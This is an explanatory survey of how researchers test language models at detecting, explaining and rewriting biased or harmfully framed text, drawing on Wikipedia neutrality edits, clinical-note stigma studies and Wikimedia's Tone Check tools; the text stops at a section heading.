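# Testing whether language models can detect, explain and rewrite biased or harmfully framed text

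## What these tests ask a model to do, and how a rewrite can fail

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to produce text. Many people now use these programs to edit writing, sometimes to make it fairer. Encyclopedia editors want sentences free of the writer's opinions, hospitals want notes that do not insult patients, and a newspaper may want to know whether its headline about a killing subtly blames the victim. To test whether a model can help, researchers give it a passage with one of these faults and ask it to find the fault, explain it, and rewrite the passage without it.

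In these tests, researchers give a model text that is already biased and examine what the model does with it. The better-known kind of bias test looks for bias in the model's own answers, for example when researchers ask for its views on immigration or have it describe people from different groups. *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues, 2019) defined the rewriting task in its modern form. The paper called its aim "neutralizing" a text, to distinguish the task from research that removes prejudice from a model's internal representations of words.

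### Framing and harmful framing

Framing is the choice of words, grammar, emphasis and attribution that leads a reader to see the same facts in a particular way. Scholars have no agreed definition, as *Semantic-based Unsupervised Framing Analysis (SUFA)* (2025) points out, and *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026) repeats an earlier description of the concept as "notoriously slippery". Most studies start from the communication scholar Robert Entman, who in 1993 described framing as selecting certain parts of a situation and making them prominent in a text. This promotes a view of what the problem is, who caused it, how to judge it and what to do about it.

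Entman's definition of framing combines two operations, choosing facts and wording them. *Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection* (Sobhy, 2026) separates them in an audit of 902,111 French headlines. Writing "Migrants are invading" when "Migrants are arriving" would do is framing by wording. An outlet that fills four in five headlines with crime stories about particular social groups is framing by selection, even if each headline is worded neutrally. A test that gives a model one passage at a time can examine only the wording, and rewriting a single headline can't restore the stories that the outlet chose not to run.

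*Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025) describes a narrower notion from psychology called equivalency framing, in which logically equivalent statements lead people to different responses. Rewriting tests depend on something close to this, since they assume that a charged sentence has a calmer version with the same content. Sobhy makes the same assumption in defining vocabulary as loaded when a neutral paraphrase would preserve the core claim about the event. Often no exact equivalent exists, which causes much of the difficulty in these tests.

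Text is harmfully framed if it demeans a group or person, shifts blame unfairly, or presents a contested judgment as fact. This definition covers both slurs and the Wikipedia sentence that called Go "the deepest game in the world", an example from Pryzant and colleagues.

### One sentence, three tasks

The following sentence is invented, and so are its clinic and its number:

> Illegals flooded the Harbor Street clinic in March, and 312 of them claimed they had no other doctor.

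Three words in it are slanted. "Illegals" is close to a slur, because it turns a legal status into a name for a person. "Flooded" is a water metaphor. Mendelsohn and Budak (2025) explain in *When People are Floods* that such metaphors present immigrants as a threatening force and the host country as a container, so reinforcing the container looks like the natural response. The effect of such wording on readers' views is less certain. Mendelsohn and Budak cite an experiment in which water metaphors raised support for a border wall, but also metaphor studies that failed to replicate and some in which extreme metaphors pushed readers the other way. The objection to "flooded" therefore rests at least as much on how it depicts people as on measured persuasion.

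The third word, "claimed", casts doubt on the speakers. Medical researchers treat being disbelieved because of a listener's prejudice as a harm in itself. *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* cites an earlier study by the same researchers, in which they found that one clinic's notes on Black patients contained more markers of doubt than its notes on White patients. The number 312 is a neutral fact, and a rewrite should keep it.

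In a detection task, the model receives a text and either says whether it is biased or marks the biased words. For the invented sentence, the right answer is "biased", or marks on "Illegals", "flooded" and "claimed". Researchers check the answer against human labels, which are less reliable than they look. When two independent readers labeled 499 headlines for Sobhy, their agreement was 0.54 on loaded vocabulary and 0.61 on threat framing, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

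In an explanation task, the model must state what is biased about a text and why. A useful explanation of "flooded" would be that the verb likens people to a natural disaster. It would not be enough to answer that the sentence is negative about migrants, since a fair report of an overcrowded clinic might be negative too. Explanations also expose wrong reasoning behind a verdict. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a sentence reporting that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. GPT-4 labeled the sentence biased on the ground that it stated an opinion as a fact, which showed that the model had missed the attribution to the advertisement.

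In a rewriting task, the model removes the bias from a text and leaves everything else in place. Pryzant and colleagues require the new version to remove the subjective bias while keeping the meaning as similar as possible. Some recent software combines the three tasks. *UnBias-Plus* (Radwan, ElKady and colleagues, 2026) presents a review assistant for human editors. The tool gives a bias type, a severity score, a reason and a replacement for each phrase it marks, and then returns a full rewrite.

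### Three ways to fail

Meaning preservation is how well a rewrite keeps the original's facts, claims and stance. Removing bias can conflict with it, as the invented sentence shows.

| Version | Text (all invented) |
|---|---|
| Original | Illegals flooded the Harbor Street clinic in March, and 312 of them claimed they had no other doctor. |
| Good rewrite | Large numbers of undocumented migrants went to the Harbor Street clinic in March, and 312 of them said they had no other doctor. |
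| Undercorrection | Undocumented migrants poured into the Harbor Street clinic in March, and 312 of them alleged they had no other doctor. |
| Overcorrection | Some people went to a clinic in March and said they had no other doctor. |
| New distortion | Large numbers of hard-working undocumented migrants went to the Harbor Street clinic in March, and 312 of them said they had no other doctor. |

Even the good rewrite involves judgment. "Flooded" implied scale as well as threat, so the rewrite has to keep "large numbers" to preserve the writer's claim. Some readers would also object to "undocumented" as slanted in the other direction.

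An undercorrection leaves harmful framing in place or swaps it for an equivalent. Here the rewrite uses a better noun, but it still has a water metaphor and still casts doubt. A program that searched only for the original three words would pass it. Ashkinaze and colleagues found a real case in a sentence about a "noted" photographer, where one GPT-4 rewrite replaced "noted" with a longer phrase that broke Wikipedia's neutrality policy just as badly.

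An overcorrection removes or weakens content that was not part of the harm, such as facts, justified criticism or the author's stance. The invented overcorrection has lost the number, the name of the clinic and any sign that the sentence is about migrants. Stance is easier to overlook than a number. If the writer had also argued that the city should close the clinic, a faithful rewrite would keep that argument, however unwelcome, and change only demeaning language in it. Overcorrection often results from deleting words outright. When Pryzant and colleagues steered their system to the word "scandal" in a headline about the politician Paul Ryan and the "Russia scandal", it deleted the word, so the headline described Ryan searching for a new focus "amid Russia".

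A new distortion is an error, claim or slant in the rewrite that the original did not contain. "Hard-working" is praise that the source doesn't support, and an editor may let it through because it sounds kind. Invented facts are worse. In *Responsibility Perspective Transfer for Italian Femicide News*, Minnema, Lai and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, rewrite sentences about the killing of women to place more responsibility on the killer. One source sentence asked how people were supposed to feel after two deaths. GPT-3 added that a man had killed first his ex-wife and then his new partner. According to a headline on the same case, the man had killed his former partner and then himself, so GPT-3 had assigned blame as instructed but invented a second murder in the process.

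### A correction for one purpose can be a fault for another

Whether a correction is good depends on the purpose of the text. Wikipedia aims for neutral wording. In an example from Pryzant and colleagues, "John McCain exposed as an unprincipled politician" becomes "John McCain described as an unprincipled politician", because "exposed" implies that the accusation is true. Their test material consists of such edits by Wikipedia contributors.

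Rewrites of patient records should be respectful as well as accurate. *Physician Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records* (Park, Saha and colleagues, 2021) calls for notes that are "informative and respectful". *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts the faults into doubting what patients report, blaming them for poor results, and describing them in maligning terms. In a rewrite, a patient who "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" becomes one who "still has 10/10 pain".

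For crime reports, Minnema and colleagues define the task as describing the same facts so that readers see the perpetrator as more responsible. For example, "Woman murdered by husband" becomes "Man murders wife".

The targets can conflict over a single word. One Wikipedia edit in the collection of Pryzant and colleagues deliberately added doubt by changing books "revealing a vast world conspiracy" to books "alleging" one. Where a Wikipedia editor wrote that a herbal medicine clinic "treats" certain conditions, a GPT-4 rewrite used "claims to treat", and Ashkinaze and colleagues thought the model had arguably applied the neutrality policy more faithfully than the editor. But Huang and colleagues list "claims" among the words that cast stigmatizing doubt on patients in medical records. Conversely, an encyclopedia editor might object to "still has 10/10 pain", which states as fact something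 only the patient can report. In the invented sentence, "said" satisfies both standards, but many sentences have no such word.

Assigning blame creates a similar conflict. When directed to edit the word "massacre", Pryzant and colleagues' system replaced it with "incident". The new word is less emotional, but in a crime report it would be a failure because it doesn't imply that anyone was killed by someone else. The headline "Man murders wife" has the opposite problem if the man is only a suspect, because it presents a contested judgment as fact.

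### Texts with nothing to correct

An unbiased control is a text with nothing to correct, which researchers include to see whether the model leaves it alone. Without controls, a model that objects to every text would appear to perform very well. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested ChatGPT 3.5 on equal numbers of biased and neutral sentences. When given no worked examples, it called 83% of the sentences biased, though only half were.

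Including unbiased texts in a test also shows whether a model that catches more bias makes more needless edits. Radwan and colleagues tested two versions of their tool on 175 biased and 175 unbiased news texts. The version with the smaller model marked more of the biased words, 85% against 71%, but it was worse at avoiding needless edits to the unbiased texts, scoring 3.97 out of 5 against 4.44. A user choosing between them would have to decide whether missed bias or needless edits matter more.

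People also introduce harmful wording when they edit clean text. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (2026) compared AI-drafted notes with the versions clinicians approved. Of 52,090 sections whose drafts contained no stigmatizing term, 4,074 (7.8%) had at least one in the approved version. The count uses a list of terms that includes "control" and "declined", which are often harmless, so the number of real harms is probably lower. The result is still a reason to measure how editing affects text that needed no changes.

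### Who decides that a rewrite succeeded

Researchers judge success in six main ways, and many studies combine several.

- They compare the model's version with a reference rewrite, meaning a correction that a person wrote. The more words the two share, the better the score.
- They use automatic scores, in which small programs rate how neutral, how fluent and how close to the original a rewrite is.
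- They use a model judge, a language model that scores another model's rewrite.
- They ask expert editors, such as experienced Wikipedia contributors or clinicians, who know the standards of their field.
- They ask ordinary readers which version seems more neutral or reads better, usually without revealing who wrote which.
- They look at decisions that people or models take after reading. Huang and colleagues, for instance, had models choose treatments on the basis of notes that the same models had rewritten.

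A reference rewrite is only one of several acceptable answers. Pryzant and colleagues examined 50 of their systems' errors and found that 42% were edits that simply differed from the Wikipedia editor's, and four in five of those still neutralized the sentence. References can also be faulty. Madanagopal and Caverlee (2023), in *Reinforced Sequence Training based Subjective Bias Correction*, found that more than 15% of human corrections to sentences with bias in several places still contained bias.

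Automatic scores need no reference, but they need balancing. Madanagopal and Caverlee trained their model to maximize a weighted sum:

R(x, y) = α·R_N(y) + β·R_S(x, y) + γ·R_F(y)

x is the original and y is the rewrite. R_N scores neutrality, R_S scores similarity of content, and R_F scores fluency, while the weights α, β and γ set how much each score counts. The neutrality term depends only on y, so a model could get a perfect neutrality score by deleting the biased half of a sentence. A rewrite such as "Some people went to a clinic in March" would score very well on neutrality. Only the similarity term, which compares x with y, penalizes the lost content. Tests on toxic posts combine three such scores into one.

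Crowdworkers in the study by Ashkinaze and colleagues mostly found the model's rewrites more neutral than those of Wikipedia's editors, although the model also changed a great deal that the editors left alone. Some of those extra changes improved grammar and style, and the crowdworkers' preference for them may have influenced their judgments of neutrality.

Model judges are cheap and fast, but they disagree with one another. In *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree*, Islam (2026) took climate messages that language models had written for different audiences and tried to reduce the differences in tone between those for men and those for women. A rule-based edit more than halved the gap on an index of persuasive wording, from 0.727 to 0.309, but a model judge's rating of the differences in framing, on a scale from 0 to 3, rose from 1.047 to 1.162. Two judges from other model families also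 rated the gap as wider after the edit, but they gave identical ratings on only 25% to 69% of items, depending on the quality they were rating.

Islam identifies a second problem, circularity. If a judge decides which rewrites to keep, the ones it keeps will score better with that judge whether or not they are better, so the score cannot also prove that the rewriting worked. Models, not people, wrote these messages, so the figures may not carry over to other texts, but the circularity would arise with any text.

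## Wikipedia sentences: rewrites compared with editors' own corrections

Wikipedia keeps every saved version of its articles, and editors usually attach a short comment saying what they changed and why. This history includes many corrections that volunteers made to make articles more neutral, and each can serve as a reference rewrite. Pryzant and colleagues collected these corrections in the Wiki Neutrality Corpus, and later researchers have tested newer models on it.

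### From edit histories to a test

The team searched for revisions from 2004 to 2019 whose comments cited Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, and found 423,823. Among other things, the policy asks editors to avoid stating opinions or seriously contested claims as facts, and to prefer nonjudgmental language. The team then filtered out revisions that changed more than one sentence, fewer than four characters or more than half of the words, and those that fixed grammar, added references or altered tables. This left 181,496 pairs of sentences from before and after a correction. The corpus also has 385,639 neutral sentences that editors left unchanged next to a corrected one.

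The filters make the corrections cleaner but also milder, because they exclude passages so slanted that an editor deleted or mostly rewrote them. Each pair also records the judgment of a single editor, who could see the whole article and perhaps its sources, while a model in a test usually sees one sentence.

Pryzant and colleagues sorted 500 of the pairs by hand into three types of bias:

- Framing bias (57.7%) is the use of subjective words tied to a point of view, a narrower idea than framing in general. One sentence said that a video game's gameplay was "pilfered from" another game, and the editor wrote "based on".
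- Epistemological bias (25.0%) changes how believable a statement seems, often by taking its truth for granted. A sentence said what a new downtown "will bring back", and the editor changed this to what "its promoters hope will bring back".
- Demographic bias (11.7%) makes assumptions about gender, race or another such category. "A lead programmer usually spends his career mired in obscurity" assumes that programmers are men, so the editor put the sentence in the plural.

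The remaining 5.6% had nothing to do with bias.

Experienced volunteers make most neutrality edits on Wikipedia. People with less than a month on the site made 15% of them, compared with 34% of edits in a random sample. Outsiders find the task hard. Pryzant and colleagues asked crowdworkers to pick the one word in a sentence that an editor had changed, and the crowdworkers were right 54% of the time, compared with 76% for a program trained on the corpus.

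### The first rewriting systems

The rewriting systems of 2019 were small programs trained only for this task, and only on sentences in which the editor had changed or deleted a single word. The better of the two main systems reproduced the editor's version exactly for 45.8% of the test sentences. A much simpler program, which always deleted the word it rated most likely to be biased, matched the editor's version for 38.2%, so a large part of neutralizing single words is deleting them.

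Word-overlap scores barely distinguished good systems from bad ones. On BLEU, a common overlap measure that runs from 0 to 100, a program that copied the biased sentence unchanged scored 91.3, and the best system scored 93.9.

Crowdworkers also compared originals with rewrites, without knowing which was which. Among the rewrites that still read fluently, they rated the editors' corrections as the most effective at reducing bias. But they also thought the editors changed the meaning more than either of the two main systems did. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 4 (totally different), the editors' corrections averaged 1.13 and the systems' rewrites averaged 1.00 and 0.76. A reference rewrite therefore may not preserve the original meaning. In one pair, an editor changed a man's "exploitation" of leased labor to his "use" of it. If he did exploit the workers, the correction removed justified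 criticism, and a model that produced the same sentence would have scored a perfect match.

### Sentences with several biased spans

Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2021) found in *WIKIBIAS* that over 30% of neutrality revisions contain two or more edits. They collected revisions much as Pryzant and colleagues had, then had trained annotators match the two versions of 4,099 sentences phrase by phrase and label every change. The annotators marked 3,593 biased spans, more than half of which were longer than one word.

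One sentence in the collection concerned a law creating a nuclear-free zone. The editor deleted the opening "It should be noted that", which tells readers what to find important, and changed "considerable support" for nuclear power to "some business support" for investigating it. The editor also changed "in order to" meet emissions targets to "which could help" meet them, because the original assumed that nuclear power would meet the targets. A model could make the first and last of these changes from the sentence alone, but the second needed outside facts, such as the support coming from business, that a model could only have guessed.

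The automatically collected pairs were also noisy. In 699 of the 4,099 pairs (17%), the annotators found no biased wording among the editor's changes, although the editor had cited neutrality. That is three times the share Pryzant and colleagues estimated for their own corpus from a smaller sample.

Programs trained on this material had trouble marking the exact extent of a biased phrase. The best one scored 48 out of 100 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms. The annotators scored 84 against the agreed labels, though they could see the editor's correction. The programs were better at rewriting. Crowdworkers judged that BART, a general text model trained on the multi-span edits, reduced bias about as much as the editors did. The older single-word system reduced it roughly half as much.

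Zhong and colleagues examined 100 outputs from these two systems and found that 30% were unchanged and 12% were more biased than the original. For example, BART changed "himself or herself" to "himself", which introduced an assumption about gender. Such cases are hard to see in average ratings, because rewrites that remove bias offset those that add it.

### Detection: three general-purpose models

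Ashkinaze and colleagues tested whether general-purpose language models, with no special training on Wikipedia edits, could detect and rewrite biased sentences when given Wikipedia's neutrality rules. For detection, they drew 300 sentences from the Wiki Neutrality Corpus. Half were biased originals and half were editors' corrections, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

The researchers tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 3.5 and GPT-4, and Mistral's Mistral-Medium. Each model received the sentences under six prompts, built from three basic versions. The first gave no definition of neutrality and relied on what the model had already learned. The second listed principles from Wikipedia's policy, and the third narrowed them to the kinds of biased language found in the corpus. Each version was used both without examples and with ten labeled edits on the same topic. For every sentence, the model had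 to return a verdict and a reason.

| Model | Accuracy across the six prompts | Average | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 0.53 to 0.57 | 0.55 | Calls neutral sentences biased |
| Mistral-Medium | 0.57 to 0.61 | 0.59 | Calls biased sentences neutral |
| GPT-4 | 0.59 to 0.63 | 0.61 | Both about equally |

Overall accuracy was 0.58. The wording of the prompt made no significant difference for any model, even when it included Wikipedia's own rules. The researchers also had GPT-4 reason step by step, gave it twenty examples with worked-out reasons, and let it write and refine its own instructions. The best of these attempts reached 0.64, which was not significantly different from the 0.63 of an ordinary prompt.

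Given the same sentences and prompts, ChatGPT 3.5 labeled too many sentences biased and Mistral-Medium too few, which suggests that they learned different standards of neutrality in training. With ten examples, ChatGPT 3.5 labeled 59% of sentences biased instead of 83%, but its accuracy barely changed. The examples made the share of sentences it labeled biased roughly correct without making it much better at identifying which ones were.

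Faulty labels do not seem to explain such low scores. When Ashkinaze and colleagues randomly relabeled 5.6% of the biased sentences as neutral, in line with Pryzant and colleagues' estimate of the label noise, accuracy hardly changed. The higher figure from Zhong and colleagues does not explain the scores either. If 17% of the sentences labeled biased were really neutral, and 15% of those labeled neutral still contained bias, a perfect detector would agree with the labels 84% of the time, far more often than any of these models did.

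Missing context is a better excuse for the models' errors. Sentences tended to be either easy or hard for all the models, and the easy ones had a giveaway, such as a "brilliant demonstration" with "excellent characterization" in an article about a novel. One of the hard ones was a statement that a bill "protects americans against discrimination" based on their genetic information. Its wording isn't plainly slanted. An editor may have objected that the bill only aimed to protect people, or that it did so incompletely, but a reader has to know something about the bill to see this.

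### The reasons behind the verdicts

The models' stated reasons help explain their errors. Ashkinaze and colleagues trained a simple statistical program to predict whether a model's verdict was correct, using only the words of its explanation. The program was right 80% of the time, compared with about 58% for always guessing "correct". Verdicts tended to be correct when the explanation pointed to a highly subjective word, such as "sadly".

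The same habit produced false alarms, such as GPT-4's over the advertisement that called Barack Obama a "hypocrite". Mistral-Medium also missed the attribution in a sentence saying that Iran's rulers had denounced the necktie as a "decadent symbol of western oppression". It flagged the phrase as a value judgment about neckties, but the judgment was the rulers' own. Neutral writing on a controversy has to report loaded opinions, so a detector that reacts to loaded words will wrongly flag much of it.

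In another case, ChatGPT 3.5 flagged a sentence that described Lehi, an armed group in British-ruled Palestine, as a "zionist paramilitary organization". It called the description seriously contested and proposed leaving out "Zionist". But Lehi was a Zionist group, and reference works such as Britannica describe it as one. The proposal was a clear overcorrection that would have removed a central fact about the group because the word sounds controversial. GPT-4 classified the same sentence as neutral and gave a sound reason.

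These explanations were a by-product of detection. Nobody scored them against a correct explanation, as is done in tests designed to measure explanation.

### Rewriting: edit precision and edit recall

For the rewriting task, Ashkinaze and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite 200 biased sentences from the corpus and compared its versions with the editors'. In half of the runs, the model rewrote the sentence directly. In the other half, it first wrote a paragraph criticizing the sentence under Wikipedia's policy, then revised the sentence based on that criticism. Half of the prompts of each kind ended with an instruction to change as few words as possible. The four combinations produced 800 rewrites.

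The researchers scored them by the words that the model and the editor took out. Let A be the set of words the model removed and B the set the editor removed, ignoring punctuation and very common words such as "the". Then:

edit precision = |A ∩ B| / |A|

edit recall = |A ∩ B| / |B|

Precision is the share of the model's removals that the editor also made, and recall is the share of the editor's removals that the model also made. An invented example shows the difference:

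| Version | Text (all invented) |
|---|---|
| Original | The acclaimed singer sadly cancelled a lengthy tour after falling ill. |
| Editor | The singer cancelled a lengthy tour after falling ill. |
| Model | The singer called off a long tour after becoming ill. |

The editor removed two words, "acclaimed" and "sadly". The model removed those two and three more, "cancelled", "lengthy" and "falling". Its recall is 2/2 = 1, because it removed both of the editor's words. Its precision is 2/5 = 0.4, because only two of its five removals matched the editor's.

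The three extra changes in this example are harmless because each swaps one neutral word for another, but precision would be just as low if the model had deleted the tour, the illness and the cancellation. Neither edit precision nor recall accounts for the words a model inserts, so both scores would have stayed the same if the model had replaced "sadly" with "tragically" or added that fans were devastated. The two measures can suggest overcorrection, but they cannot detect a new distortion or an undercorrection that replaces one slanted word with another.

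Across all 800 rewrites, GPT-4 had a recall of 0.79 and a precision of 0.37. It removed most of what the editor removed, but nearly two thirds of what it removed was text the editor had kept. The prompting method made a large difference. The word counts below are averages per sentence and again leave out very common words.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Words removed | Words added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
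| Self-critique | 0.29 | 0.89 | 8.4 | 17.5 |
| Self-critique, minimal edits | 0.36 | 0.82 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Direct rewrite | 0.37 | 0.77 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Direct rewrite, minimal edits | 0.47 | 0.67 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Wikipedia editors | n/a | n/a | 2.4 | 1.4 |

Methods with higher precision had lower recall. When the model criticized the sentence first, it caught more of the bias the editor had corrected but also made many more needless edits. Asking for restraint reduced the needless edits but made the model miss more of the bias. Even the most restrained method changed about six words, while the editors changed fewer than four.

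Ashkinaze and colleagues report that GPT-4 neutralized sentences mainly by adding words, while the editors mainly deleted them. On average, GPT-4 added 8.0 words and removed 5.8, but this pattern comes from the self-critique step. When GPT-4 rewrote directly, it removed slightly more words than it added. A model that has just written a paragraph of objections may try to answer all of them, for instance by inserting qualifications.

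Two members of the team read 48 rewrites closely and found unnecessary additions in 14 and unnecessary removals in 3. Most of the additions were hedges or needless attempts to present both sides. In a sentence about which operating systems support a certain feature, the model added a warning that support can vary and that readers should check the documentation. In a sentence about evolution, it added the true but unnecessary statement that the theory has a vast body of evidence behind it. The two readers found no invented facts, but in only 48 rewrites they could easily have missed an error that occurs once in fifty.

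### Readers preferred the model

So far the editor's version has served as the correct answer. Ashkinaze and colleagues also asked 147 American adults, recruited online, to compare the editors' rewrites with GPT-4's. The participants first read an introduction to neutral wording on Wikipedia and practiced on three sentences. Each participant then saw ten biased sentences, along with a Wikipedia editor's correction and a GPT-4 correction for each, unlabeled and in random order. All the GPT-4 versions came from prompts that asked for minimal edits.

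The participants chose the model's version as more neutral in 70% of comparisons when the model had rewritten the sentence directly, and in 69% when it had criticized the sentence first. They chose it as more fluent in 65% and 57% of comparisons, respectively. The preference for the model remained in a small follow-up in which 20 people could also answer that there was no substantial difference. Misunderstanding of the task did not explain the preference, since the share choosing the model's version as more neutral rose to 75% among participants who answered all three practice questions correctly.

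The extra edits did not seem to bother readers. They thought GPT-4 removed information unrelated to neutrality in about 41% of its rewrites, compared with about 40% for the editors. They thought information had been added in 28% of the editors' versions, 27% of the direct rewrites and 34% of the self-critique rewrites. Judging by these responses, GPT-4's low precision looks more like a difference in style than a loss of content.

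The 70% figure does not establish that GPT-4 understands neutrality better than Wikipedia's editors. Besides the model's tidying of grammar and style, its training may have helped, since developers train such models on human ratings, which favors text that people generally like. The display also marked the changes in each version, so a more heavily edited sentence may have looked more thoroughly corrected. Most importantly, readers who see a single sentence can judge how neutral it sounds but cannot check whether it is still accurate. Their judgment matters because most Wikipedia users are in the same position, but an editor also has to check whether the sources support the new wording.

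### When the editor and the model disagree

Individual cases show why neither the editors nor GPT-4 can serve as the standard. The article on the herbal medicine clinic originally said that the clinic "can treat" many health conditions. The editor changed this to "treats", which made the medical claim stronger. GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat" when it criticized the sentence first, and "provides services for" when it rewrote the sentence directly. Both improve on the editor's version because neither asserts that the treatments work, but "provides services for" is the better one because "claims" implies how believable the statement is, which the prompt told the model to avoid.

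In the caption about the "noted" photographer Mathew Brady, the editor made the better edit by deleting "noted". GPT-4, using the self-critique method, replaced it with "widely recognized for his contributions to photography". GPT-4 would still get full credit for removing "noted", because the edit scores don't measure what it added. In the clinic case, the same scores would count the editor's questionable change as the right answer.

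A third case is less clear than the researchers suggest. An editor left the word "gimmick" in an article about a wrestler, the model removed it, and Ashkinaze and colleagues count this among the cases where the model was arguably more faithful to the policy. The word is dismissive in ordinary English, so a general reader would probably agree with the model. But in professional wrestling it is the usual term for a performer's stage character, and an editor who knows the subject would have good reason to keep it.

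Disagreements with the editor therefore include improvements, errors, and changes that do not affect neutrality. A precision of 0.37 does not show how common each is. To find out, researchers would need a panel of experienced editors to judge both versions of each sentence, with the article and its sources at hand. Ashkinaze and colleagues say that such a panel would be the ideal comparison but is difficult to recruit.

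Somebody has to check every change to a Wikipedia article, even a harmless one, and volunteers may resent a tool that rewrites their prose when only one word was at fault. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people flag the biased sentences and a model draft the corrections, since GPT-4 did much better at rewriting than at detecting bias.

Their rewriting test already followed this arrangement, because an editor had flagged every sentence in it. It included no neutral sentences, but the detection results give some idea of what would happen if a model also chose which sentences to rewrite. On average, the three models recognized 63% of the biased sentences and wrongly flagged 47% of the neutral ones. If 50 of 1,000 sentences were biased, a model with these average rates would flag about 32 of them and about 447 of the 950 neutral ones, so only about one flag in fifteen would be correct.

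### Since 2024: new rules and automated tone checks

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested three models from early 2024. Developers have released several generations since, so the scores don't measure current models. GPT-4, the strongest of the three, did best at detection, so later models may well do better. But Ashkinaze and colleagues also suggest that models may absorb a general notion of neutrality from the web that instructions alone cannot adapt to one community's practice. If so, greater ability would help less than expected.

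Researchers now use language models to judge neutrality on a larger scale. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) compares Wikipedia with Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that the company xAI produces with AI. Several models rated whole articles on a five-point scale, from strongly biased against a subject to strongly biased in its favor, using a definition of neutrality based on Wikipedia's policy. When the researchers reworded the definition, the direction of the ratings hardly changed. This stability does not show that experienced Wikipedia editors would agree with the ratings, and the 2024 models failed to match editors' judgments.

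404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports that on March 20, 2026, English Wikipedia's volunteers adopted a policy against using language models to generate or rewrite article content. The previous guideline had covered only new articles written from scratch, according to Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) lists two exceptions, translation and basic copyedits to an editor's own writing. A person must review the copyedits, and the model must not add content of its own. The ban was still in force in October, when International Business Times UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) appeared. An editor who pasted GPT-4's rewrite of someone else's biased sentence into an article would now break the rules, even if readers found the rewrite neutral.

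The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, has built a model to detect promotional and other non-neutral language, which editors call "peacock" words. The foundation's *Product Analytics* plan for one of its tools cites an analysis of English Wikipedia from October 2024 that found peacock words in 56% of newer volunteers' edits that added content. Other editors undid 22% of the edits containing these words.

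Tone Check, one tool that uses the model, checks text while a person is writing. If the model's score for a passage exceeds a threshold (0.8 out of 1 by default in the Wikimedia Foundation's code), the editing window displays a warning to reconsider the tone. The writer can revise the passage or dismiss the warning. Tone Check does not write a replacement, so it cannot add a false claim or an unnecessary hedge.

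The Wikimedia Foundation began a randomized test of Tone Check on the French, Japanese and Portuguese Wikipedias in September 2025. Its plan, *Run an A/B test to evaluate impact of Tone Check*, measured success partly by how many edits were published without biased language and partly by how many went 48 hours without being reverted. Reverts are the more convincing measure because they depend on other editors' decisions rather than on bias-detection software, but they are still a rough measure because editors revert for many reasons besides tone.

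The Wikimedia Foundation's *Report on Tone Check leading indicators* gives results for the first two weeks. The tool showed a warning in 125 of 1,377 published edits that added content, or 9%. In 57% of the edits with a warning, the writer dismissed at least one. The false alarms over quoted opinions suggest that some of these dismissals were correct, but the count does not separate them from cases in which a newcomer ignored good advice.

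The revert rate was 5.3% lower on desktop computers and 19% lower on mobile devices than for similar edits by people who did not have the tool. When writers changed the text in response to a warning, the revert rate was almost half that of the comparison group. Writers who accept advice are probably more careful to begin with, so that difference cannot all be attributed to the tool. The foundation cautioned that it needed more data to confirm many of these early findings. It considered lowering the threshold so that the tool would catch more, but did not change it during the test. It has since turned Tone Check on by default at the three test Wikipedias.

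Another tool, Revise Tone, applies the same model to existing articles. It highlights a passage that may be biased and invites a newcomer to rewrite it. In a test on the Arabic, English, French and Portuguese Wikipedias, newcomers completed 38.7% more of these tasks than of the standard copyediting task, with no drop in the quality of their edits, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Revise Tone Structured Task*. The test ended on July 9, 2026, and the tool is now available to everyone on those four sites. The higher completion rate shows that newcomers are willing to do the work, but it doesn't measure whether their new sentences are more neutral.

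On English Wikipedia, a model finds the suspect passages and people write the corrections. Ashkinaze and colleagues proposed the reverse because general-purpose models detected bias poorly. The Wikimedia Foundation's tools use a specialized model with a high threshold and leave the final decision to a person, so a false alarm takes a moment's attention but does not damage the article. The foundation wants to evaluate the model separately for each new site before extending the tools to it, because each Wikipedia has its own rules about what counts as biased language.

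## Implied stereotypes and hidden blame: bias that no single word carries

In most of the Wikipedia sentences, an editor could point to the words at fault. *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) begins with a remark that has no such words: "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women". A program that checked it against a list of loaded words would find nothing. But hiring more women would require lower standards only if the women were less qualified, and most listeners supply that premise themselves.

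Grammar can also hide blame. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes two common devices. A passive sentence can leave out whoever acted, as in "Mistakes were made". Nominalization turns a verb into a noun, so that an act looks like something that simply happened, as in "The destruction occurred" instead of "The army destroyed it". The sentences below could all describe the same event.

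| Sentence (all invented) | What the grammar does |
|---|---|
| A guard shot a prisoner. | Names the guard as the one who acted |
| A prisoner was shot by a guard. | Moves the guard to the end |
| A prisoner was shot. | Leaves the guard out |
| A prisoner died in a shooting. | Turns the act into an event |
| An argument turned deadly for a prisoner. | Puts the argument in the guard's place |

A list of violent words would flag the first sentence, which is the most informative, but not the last. Leaving out the agent is sometimes right, though. If nobody knows who fired, "A prisoner was shot" is accurate, and naming a guard would introduce a distortion.

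Models that read whole sentences can also miss blame of this kind. Sobhy reports that the model in the French headline audit missed the accusation in a headline saying that at the oil company TotalEnergies, "destroying the planet is still highly profitable". The headline never makes the company the subject of "destroy". The model also made the opposite error, counting a headline as blame because it quoted an armed man's talk of "mafia judges", even though the accusation came from the man and not the newspaper.

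### Social Bias Frames: writing out what a post implies

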